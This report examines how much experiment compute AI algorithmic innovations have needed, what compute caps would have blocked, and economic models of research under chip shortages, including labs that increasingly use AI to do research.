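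An innovation can need a lot of computation but little hardware, or the reverse. The paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 chips. One H800 at 30% utilization could repeat that work in a day and a half. FlashAttention took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 16 times as much, on hardware equivalent to two or three H100s. ZeRO, which divides an optimizer's stored data among many chips so that none needs a full copy, took almost no FLOP but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

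ZeRO needed very few FLOP because it doesn't change the mathematics of training. Its developers already knew that the trained model would be the same with or without it, so they only had to run a few training steps on a large cluster to show that it worked. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP, most of them for this reason. A university group with one machine could have developed the transformer but not ZeRO, which needed a large cluster, if only briefly. A lab whose large cluster is busy can fit such tests between other jobs.

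### What a cap would have blocked

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed if regulators had capped their compute. One cap was roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the compute used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. By the catalog's figures, 21 of the 36 innovations needed less than that, including the nine with negligible FLOP. The count is the same for any cap from 1.91 to 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations.

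The hardware result is less certain because the catalog has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations. Of the other 23, 13 used less capacity than eight H100s provide, and one used almost exactly that much. Seven of the innovations without a hardware figure took more FLOP than eight H100s could deliver in a year at 30% utilization. If the cap would have blocked those seven, between 14 and 20 of the 36 innovations would have been possible under it, which is still around half.

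Both caps are far tighter than any limit the better-known Chinese labs face. In one year, MiniMax spent enough outside its final runs to rent about 6,200 chips for the whole year. The 36 papers together used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek needed to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. That is about 1.4 million H800 hours at 30% utilization. MiniMax's spending outside final runs that year would have covered it 39 times.

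However, the claim about experiment compute concerns how many innovations a lab can develop in a year, while the caps test only whether it could have developed each one at all. A lab that can run only one GPT-2-sized experiment at a time could develop all 21 surviving innovations one after another, but much more slowly than a lab that could run a hundred at once. The 36 innovations in the catalog also came from companies and universities in several countries over about a decade, so no single lab had to develop them all.

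### Newer innovations used more compute

Excluding innovations that needed negligible FLOP, the FLOP needed per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (interval 1.44 to 2.76). Computing per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation roughly doubled annually.

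If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding those with negligible FLOP, about 10²⁴ FLOP. At 30% utilization, 1,000 H100s would take 39 days to do that much computation. Barnett accepts that caps at these levels might slow progress, though they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025. The projection is very uncertain. Over four years, FLOP per innovation would grow 12-fold at the low end of the confidence interval and 131-fold at the high end.

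If the trend reflects how much compute innovations need, a lab has to multiply its experiment compute by about 2.5 each year to keep finding improvements at the same rate. A lab that can't buy chips that quickly would slow down even if it kept all the chips it had. For comparison, OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

But the trend may partly reflect how much compute researchers had. Barnett found that papers using more hardware also used more FLOP, and thought that larger clusters probably explained some of the growth. None of the eight innovations from 2024 would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap, but five were DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek was choosing methods for a very large model that it was about to train. One of DeepSeek's five, a way of balancing work among a model's experts, took 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a more careful team might have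 reduced that enough to fit under the cap.

DeepSeek's innovations are also evidence against the idea that export controls keep Chinese labs from doing compute-intensive research. Its five innovations include four of the eight catalog entries that took the most FLOP. Together, the five took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 500,000 H800 hours. That is about two days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek and High-Flyer had. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own methods, so the catalog probably overstates the Chinese share of innovation, but this doesn't affect the size of the experiments.

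### Failed attempts and other missing compute

Papers usually describe what worked, so Barnett treats the catalog's figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The innovations could have required less than these figures, because researchers with less compute could have been more efficient.

Nobody has published a reliable ratio of total to reported compute, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find one. The table shows how many innovations would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap if each had really used 10 or 100 times its published compute. Both counts include the nine innovations with negligible FLOP, on the assumption that they would still have fitted.

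| Year published | Innovations | Under the cap as published | If true compute is 10 times higher | If 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 21 | 15 | 12 |

The share within the cap falls from 58% to 42% with a tenfold increase and to 33% with a hundredfold increase. It falls slowly because the nine never exceed the cap and the other estimates range so widely, with the largest about 200,000 times the smallest. Without the nine, the count within the cap drops from 12 of 27 to 6 and then to 3. The transformer stays within the cap after a tenfold increase but not after a hundredfold one.

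Unreported work has a much larger effect on how long research takes. At the published figures, MiniMax's yearly compute budget outside final runs would cover the whole catalog in nine days. If the true compute were 10 times higher, it would take three months, and at 100 times, about two and a half years. Even at 100 times, OpenAI's 2024 budget outside final runs would cover the catalog in about three weeks. A lab with few chips could therefore have enough compute for any one of these innovations and still take years longer than a lab with many chips to develop them all.

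A multiple of 100 may be close to the upper limit for DeepSeek. Its estimated 10,000 H800s could have provided about 88 million GPU-hours in a year, which is 170 times what its five innovations took according to their papers, but those chips also had to train released models and serve users. The limit would be higher if DeepSeek made heavy use of its other chips.

The catalog also leaves out the earlier research that each paper builds on and most of the later work of checking that a method holds up in larger models. Two entries suggest how much compute checking can take. The original paper on fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek then used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 30% more, to check the method for itself. DeepSeek's test of predicting two tokens ahead, described earlier, used a little under half as much compute as the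 original paper on the idea.

The catalog covers only open models, so it leaves out methods that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret, which may have needed larger experiments. It also excludes post-training. Barnett thought post-training innovations might need less compute, because post-training itself usually used less compute at the time, but noted that reinforcement learning could change this. The reinforcement-learning study described earlier took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, while the most compute-heavy entry in the catalog would take about 360,000 H800 hours.

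Barnett's final caveat is that the catalog records how people worked when leading labs had plenty of compute. With less, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods that need less compute to develop. That would reduce the effect of a chip shortage, which strengthens the case against the claim. But Barnett also expects such methods to be more useful for models that need less compute to train, so a lab that adapts this way might miss innovations that depend on scale.

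### Recent methods from Moonshot

The catalog ends in December 2024. Three later papers from Moonshot describe methods that the company went on to use in its largest models, and they give enough detail to estimate the compute used in their experiments with the same six-FLOP rule.

Other researchers had developed the optimizer Muon and tested it on small models. When Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) tried it on larger models with more text, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, its advantage over AdamW shrank. They found that some of the model's weights were growing too large, and fixed this by adding weight decay. They tested the fix by training three 800-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, which took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Comparing Muon with AdamW at five model sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, took about the same amount of compute. In that comparison, Muon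 needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss.

Either test would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap. Liu and colleagues then ran a comparison that took about 11 times as much compute as the smaller tests combined. They trained two models with 15 billion parameters each, 2.2 billion of them active, one with Muon and one with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon model scored 37.2 on HumanEval and the AdamW model 29.3, but their MMLU scores were almost equal. Even this comparison didn't expose the exploding attention logits that *Kimi K2* describes in a model with 9 billion active parameters.

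Moonshot's second method changes attention. In full attention, a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of memory and computation on long texts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, replaced three of every four attention layers with a version that keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as it reads. They chose that ratio after testing five mixtures on a small model. They then trained four models, each with 3 billion active parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The new design scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 47.2 for full attention. The team reused settings tuned for full attention in the small-scale comparisons, so *Kimi Linear* suggests that more tuning would improve the new design further.

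The third method changes how layers pass information on. A standard transformer adds each layer's output to a running total with equal weight, so each layer counts for less as a model gets deeper. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead let each layer learn how much to draw from each earlier one. In the main test, described in Raschka's guide of the same title, Moonshot trained two models from scratch, one with the change and one without. The new version matched or beat the standard one on every benchmark reported, and added about 4% overhead to training.

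| Method | Published | Smaller tests (FLOP) | Largest comparison | Largest comparison (FLOP) | All runs counted (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon at scale | February 2025 | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 2 models, 1.2 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10²² | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 4 models, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| Attention Residuals | March 2026 | Not counted | 2 models, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.0 × 10²² | At least 5.0 × 10²² |

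The last column includes the longer runs, of 5.7 trillion tokens each, that produced the models Moonshot released with the first two papers. The figures leave out searches for good settings, reinforcement-learning tests and failed experiments.

All three methods took far more compute than the GPT-2 cap would allow. Each was within a factor of four of Barnett's trend, which implies about 6 × 10²² FLOP for 2025 and 1.6 × 10²³ for 2026. But Moonshot had more than enough compute for all three, which together took about 12% as much as the final pre-training run for Kimi K2.

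Other developers have since spent more compute on Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared it with AdamW on two larger designs, at about 5 × 10²² FLOP per run, so the comparisons took at least 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice Moonshot's total. They showed that Muon worked better when AdamW still handled one type of weight. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) used 81 tiny runs to test one proposed change to Muon's weight decay. At the smallest model size, about 90% of the apparent gain disappeared once the standard version had equally good settings, but the remaining gain grew with model size. By then Microsoft was using Muon for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the developers of all the leading open mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published training recipes were also using Muon.

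Moonshot put the other two methods into Kimi K3, whose weights it released on July 27, 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The model has an estimated 50 billion active parameters, about 17 times as many as the models in the largest published tests of either method. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot's figure that training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's because of these two methods, a sparser design, and better data and training recipes.

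The same article reports that a model with Attention Residuals matched a standard one with 20% less training compute. On a final run the size of Kimi K2's, that would save about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 12 times what the main test took. Moonshot could have run ten failed tests of the same size and still saved compute overall after training a single model. A lab whose final run was ten times larger would save ten times as much from the same test, so it could try many more ideas that might fail before it used up the savings.

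## Economic models of research with too little compute

Published papers show how much compute past discoveries took, but not how much longer a lab would need to make them with a tenth of the chips. Economists approach that question by treating research as production from two inputs, researchers' work and experiment compute. The answer depends mostly on how well one input can replace the other. A shortage of chips slows a lab only a little if its researchers can skip most experiments by choosing more carefully which ones to run, but it slows the lab a lot if every good idea still needs the same tests.

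### Research as production from two inputs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is researchers' work, and F is effective research effort, the amount of useful research the two produce together. The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for missing compute with more or better work. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra work helps little once compute is scarce. As σ approaches 0, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, so the scarcer one limits F. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists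 call Cobb–Douglas.

Suppose a large lab's compute and its researchers' work each equal 1 and have equal weights. A small lab has the same researchers and a tenth of the compute, so K is 0.1. At σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and F = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 1 ÷ 5.5, so the small lab's research effort is 1/5.5 of the large lab's. The table gives the results for other values of σ and for a heavier weight on compute.

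| σ | Fall in research effort, equal weights | Fall with two-thirds weight on compute | Researchers needed to make up the loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.2-fold | 3.1-fold | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 5.5-fold | 7.0-fold | No number is enough |
| Approaching 0 | 10-fold | 10-fold | No number is enough |

At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would raise the small lab's effort only from 18% to 20% of the large lab's. At σ = 2.58, the formula implies that a lab with no compute would still produce about a third of the large lab's research, which is absurd for a field that depends on training models. A high σ can therefore hold only over a limited range of compute levels, and a tenth of the large lab's compute may be outside that range.

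Equal weights are probably too low for compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a lab minimizes its costs, the share of spending on an input equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the rest, its weight at a large lab is about two-thirds, and a compute shortage reduces research effort more than it would under equal weights.

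### Parallel work and the length of the lag

In Whitfill and Wu's model, methods improve at a rate of θ × A^φ × F^λ, where F is research effort, A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of improvement, because of a penalty for working in parallel. Ten teams working at once may duplicate one another's work, and experiments that start at the same time can't use each other's results. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also includes diminishing returns to parallel labor as a separate assumption.

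The penalty reduces the effect of a compute shortage because the large lab gets less out of its extra experiments. If λ is 0.5, the equal-weight reductions in research effort by factors of 2.2, 3.2, 5.5 and 10 slow progress by factors of only 1.5, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.2. But λ applies to all research effort in this formula, and nobody has measured it well for AI labs.

The exponent φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. If they get harder, as they have in most industries, the leading lab faces harder problems than the lab behind it. The gap then stops growing once the follower's problems are easy enough that it can match the leader's rate of improvement with less effort.

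Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures allow an estimate of that gap. The researchers assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which implies that in the long run algorithms improve in proportion to research effort. A lab whose effort is always 5.5 times lower than the leader's would then be about 19 months behind, the time it takes the leader's algorithms to improve 5.5-fold. With σ at 2.58 the lag would be about 8 months, and with σ near 0 about 25 months. These estimates hold only if the smaller lab's inputs also triple each year and it copies nothing. Liang's estimate that DeepSeek trails the US leaders by 12 to 18 months falls within this range, but it can't show which σ is right, because DeepSeek also learns from other labs and trains smaller models.

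### Two estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They counted 27 firm-years, although the date ranges they list add up to 25. For each firm-year, they estimated headcount, average pay, the price of renting compute, and the compute used to train the firm's models.

Their method relies on how firms respond to prices. A firm that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more of whichever input gets cheaper. The formula above then implies that

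ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a firm with σ = 2.58 uses six times as much compute per researcher, compared with only 1.4 times as much if σ = 0.5. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ = 2.58 by fitting this relationship to their data, with a separate constant for each firm. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and firms had increased compute per employee by an even larger factor, so the two inputs looked like strong substitutes.

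They worried, however, that a fixed amount of compute buys less useful research as models grow. In a second specification, they replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The number x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest run, x is 1,000. This time Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that experiments and researchers are perfect complements.

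The two results differ because the price of an operation and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions. If a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, a near-full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Wages fell as a share of research costs throughout the period. Under the first specification, this means firms shifted toward the input that was getting cheaper. Under the second, firms spent relatively more on experiments even though the price of experiments was rising faster than wages, as firms do when they can't easily replace one input with the other.

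The choice of specification matters more than the statistical error within each one. Using Whitfill and Wu's simulated standard errors, the 95% interval for the first σ runs from about 1.3 to 3.9, so in the equal-weight example a tenfold shortage of compute cuts research effort by a factor of 2.0 to 2.7. The interval for the second σ reaches up to about 0.7, so a tenfold shortage of experiments cuts effort by a factor of 4 to 10.

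In one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and work slight complements instead of strong substitutes. This contradicts their statement that all the checks gave qualitatively similar results. The second estimate stayed close to 0 in most checks, but it has a more basic problem.

### The assumption about research compute

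Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm in every year. They based this ratio on a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments at x ÷ 3 throughout, so the second specification contains no information about how many experiments labs actually ran.

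It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, since research compute is training compute divided by three. Once those terms cancel, only headcount is left to be explained. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends on how headcount changed with wages and compute prices, after controlling for the size of training runs. The second regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but much of that fit comes from having training compute on both sides.

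The same problem weakens one of Whitfill and Wu's arguments against their first specification. They point out that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. However, the dependent variable was calculated from training compute, so training compute was almost certain to explain most of the variation in it.

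Later spending estimates suggest that Whitfill and Wu's ratio of experiment to training compute, about one third, was far too low. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute went to something other than final training runs, which implies that experiments got about nine times as much money as those runs. Whitfill and Wu applied their ratio to the training compute of released models, so they may have understated OpenAI's 2024 research compute by a factor of almost 30.

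That error would not bias the estimates of σ if the true ratio had been constant, because taking logarithms turns a fixed ratio into part of the constant. Differences between firms would not bias them either, because each firm has its own constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a ratio that changed over time would be a serious problem, and they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong". If labs gave relatively more compute to experiments as compute became cheaper, both estimates are probably too low. The published accounts cover too few years to check whether this happened between 2014 and 2024.

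### What the estimates mean for a lab with few chips

Whitfill and Wu studied whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and their data provide little evidence about labs short of chips. DeepSeek is the only such lab in the sample, and the listed data for it cover two years. Their model also gives each firm its own constant, which removes any lasting difference between DeepSeek and the others, so the estimates come from changes within firms over time. The method assumes that firms can rent as much compute as they want at the market price, which export controls are meant to prevent.

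The second specification also implies that a small lab has no shortage of experiment compute if it accepts smaller models. In the earlier example, a large lab uses 10 units of compute for its final run and 90 for experiments. A small lab with 10 units in total could use 1 and 9, and both labs could then run nine full-size experiments for every final run. If the small lab instead uses 5 units for its final run to stay closer to the large lab in model size, it can run only one full-size experiment, and with σ near 0 its research effort falls ninefold. Under this formula, trying to match rivals' models without matching their experiments therefore reduces a lab's research effort more than having few chips does.

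This calculation also assumes that a method developed for small models is as valuable as one developed for large models. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that better algorithms have given larger gains to developers with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite that work for rates of 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale, which would compound over three years to about 3.4-fold and 15.6-fold. A small lab could therefore still improve more slowly than a large one, even if it could run enough experiments for its own models.

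A year after publishing their paper, Whitfill and Wu joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling its findings inconclusive. The group proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But answers about doubling may not distinguish well between values of σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 47% at σ = 2.58, a difference that few managers could judge. Cutting compute to a tenth lowers effort by a factor of 5.5 at σ = 0.5 and 2.2 at σ = 2.58. Researchers would therefore learn more about σ by asking managers what they would lose in a severe shortage than by asking what they would gain from modest growth.

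### Whether experiments have to grow with models

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They think that whether compute is a bottleneck depends on whether the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. They also think researchers may learn to extrapolate better from small models, which in Whitfill and Wu's terms would raise x. A small lab with a tenth of its rivals' research compute would make up for the difference if it learned to rely on experiments a tenth the size of those its rivals need.

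Tom Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. His *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. Davidson replies that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can do fewer runs at the largest scale.

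Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates of about 3.3-fold a year for the world's stock of AI chips and four- to fivefold a year for the compute in large training runs. If both rates hold, the number of full-size runs that the world's chips can support falls by roughly a sixth to a third each year. If σ is near 0, this decline should have slowed algorithmic progress noticeably, unless researchers were also getting better at extrapolating.

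Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, accepted part of this argument in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The paper suggested that leading labs can find most scale-dependent methods with medium-sized experiments. But a "small" experiment at such a lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outside researchers have. Labs with more compute would still have an advantage, because they could search for ideas in experiments large enough to show the effect.

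A commenter on the forum version objected that the transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention were all first developed with about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly ten million times less than the largest training runs when the comment was written in 2025. The commenter argued that the main question is whether small experiments can predict large gains, and that the gains can be small at first. The commenter admitted that these examples may be unrepresentative, since large single advances are probably easier to spot than most.

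Another reader raised a problem for both sides. If new methods help more at larger scales, past progress may have depended on models getting bigger, in which case progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* frames the issue as whether algorithms would have improved more slowly without the expansion of data centers, which nobody can test directly.

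Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of how algorithms and training compute determine a model's capability. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute, A × T. In an extreme alternative, it is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms are useless without enough training compute. Cutting T to a tenth lowers capability tenfold in the first model. In the second, it lowers capability a hundredfold if A was at least as large as the original T. A lab in that position would gain nothing from more experiments until it had enough compute for a larger training run.

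But they offer another reason that past methods worked best at large scale. Labs expected to have more compute each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that would help only smaller models, or methods that needed more compute than they had. If so, a lab with few chips could aim for different discoveries, and past data from large labs would overstate how much a shortage must slow its research.

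### A forum estimate of the slowdown

The commenter who objected to Josephson's argument also guessed that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. The guess uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, equivalent to σ = 1, in which progress depends on compute raised to the power 0.5, so the cut would slow progress by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. Survey answers collected for the scenario *AI 2027* implied a power of 0.43, which gives a factor of 2.0.

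The commenter's higher estimate, a 3.5-fold slowdown for research done entirely by AI, also counts the loss of AI researchers working in parallel. Those that remained would be as fast and capable as before, and losing parallel workers does less harm than slowing every worker down. The commenter therefore added an exponent of only 0.25 for the lost workers to the 0.5 for experiments. This gives a slowdown of 5^0.75, or 3.3, which the commenter rounded up because experiments might matter more once AI does the research. For a tenfold cut in compute, the same exponents give slowdowns of 3.2 with human researchers and 5.6 with AI.

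These figures apply to small changes from the present position of leading labs. Assuming that σ is 1 gives a result halfway between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, without evidence about which is closer to the truth. The commenter thought that a shortage of outside data could make the slowdown smaller, but doubted that the effect would be large.

### When AI does the research

AI already does some of this work. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work under only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. To make the estimate, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 kinds of tasks, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had taken over each one (Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). Research has sped up less than the 26% figure might suggest. The company said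 in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

AI can reduce the number of experiments a lab needs by choosing them better. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If AI raises the share of tested ideas that work from one in ten to two in ten, a lab needs half as many tests for each improvement. But large labs can use the same help, so it narrows the gap only if labs with few chips benefit more.

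AI also produces ideas and code faster than people do, which makes experiments scarcer relative to ideas. The example below starts with the same two labs, one with a tenth of the other's experiment compute. The figures are the large lab's research effort divided by the small lab's, with equal weights.

| σ | Same human researchers | Both labs get 100 times as much labor | AI does nearly all the work, and labor depends on chips |
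|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 10 |

If AI labor were free and equally available to both labs, the effect would depend entirely on σ. If labor and compute were strong substitutes, the small lab would nearly catch up, because abundant labor would make up for the experiments it couldn't run. If they were complements, labor would no longer limit either lab, and the small lab's research effort would fall almost in proportion to its compute.

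However, running AI researchers takes chips too. If both labs divide their chips in the same way, the small lab has a tenth of the AI labor as well as a tenth of the experiments. Its research effort is then a tenth of the large lab's whatever the value of σ, because the formula has constant returns to scale. A penalty for parallel work would again reduce the effect on progress, to a factor of 3.2 if λ is 0.5.

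Labs have started to shift compute toward AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI didn't disclose the share, so outsiders can't tell how much compute the increase took from experiments. Chinese labs may avoid part of this trade-off by running AI researchers on domestic chips, which they already consider good enough for inference, and keeping their Nvidia chips for experiments.

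Tadepalli models labor in more detail. In the model, AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. The tasks are complements, with a baseline σ of 0.61. This σ describes how well AI labor can replace human labor, not how well either can replace experiments. Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiment compute out of the model.

Even so, the model shows why a shortage of chips matters more as AI improves. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers. The large lab has enough chips to run AI equal to another 9,000 researchers, and the small lab enough for 900. When AI can do 26% of tasks, the large lab has the research capacity of about 2,020 people and the small lab of about 1,640, a difference of only 23%. Human work on the other tasks limits both labs, and even with unlimited chips neither could get beyond about 2,160. When AI can do 90% of tasks, the large lab reaches 10,000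 and the small lab only 1,900. The small lab's AI could do most of the work, but the lab doesn't have enough compute to run it, so people still do some of the tasks that AI could do. Adding experiments to the model would probably widen the gap.

Tadepalli also used the model to test whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Research kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The usual obstacle was that the compute needed to run AI labor fell too slowly to keep up with the growing range of tasks AI could do, which happened in 80% of simulations. A lab short of chips would therefore gain more from reducing the compute its AI researchers need than from extending what they can do.

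Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute as a possible bottleneck in their theory but have too little data to estimate its effect. They instead calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's index. If each point raised research effort by about 15%, the 1% improvement would raise effort by about 1%, enough to sustain the acceleration under their other assumptions.

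They estimate that the actual gain is at most about 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If productivity had only doubled over those 16 points, the gain would be about 4% per point. At either rate, AI research would still need more compute, more people or both to keep accelerating, though they think the gain per point has been rising.

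In another version of their model, more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute for experiments and leads to still better AI. This works for a company that can buy chips at a steady price. But just after DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan, Liang told investors that the company would struggle to spend the money on chips quickly. For a lab in that position, more revenue may not lead to many more experiments.

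## Experiment budgets and research output at Western labs

Western labs can buy or rent as many chips as they can afford and suppliers can deliver. If experiment compute limits research, labs with more compute should produce more research. Enough is known about OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) to compare them roughly.

### Compute and capability scores

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute each lab had for research, training and inference. The table gives these estimates in millions of H100 equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. H100 equivalents measure a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to that of Nvidia's H100. The table also shows scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

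| Lab | Compute, end of 2024 | Compute, end of 2025 | R&D part, end of 2025 | A 2025 model | A 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | About 0.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Perhaps 1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Over half of spending | Claude Opus 4.5, 149.6 | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 |
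| Meta | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Unknown | Llama 4 Behemoth, never released | Muse Spark, 154.6 |
| xAI | 0.20 | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | Unknown | Grok 4, 147.1 | Grok 4.3 Beta, 148.9 |

The R&D figures are the least reliable in the table. OpenAI's figure assumes the roughly even split between R&D and inference described earlier. For DeepMind, Epoch AI started from the $16.8 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending in 2025 on activities that were mostly AI research. If half of that had gone to compute, DeepMind would have had more than a million H100 equivalents for R&D alone, which Epoch AI thought might be too high. None of these figures separates experiments from final training runs.

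Labs with more compute did tend to score higher. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. For five labs it is

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 20

where d is the difference between a lab's two ranks. Ordered by compute at the end of 2025 and by the 2026 scores, only DeepMind and Anthropic trade places, so ρ is 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orderings would do at least that well, a 4% chance if compute and scores had nothing to do with each other.

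Small changes weaken the result. Replacing GPT-5.5 Pro with the standard version, which scored 158.6, puts Anthropic first and lowers ρ to 0.7. DeepMind may also have had more compute than OpenAI, since their ranges overlap. Ranking DeepMind above OpenAI in compute as well lowers ρ to 0.6, and chance would produce a correlation at least that high 18% of the time.

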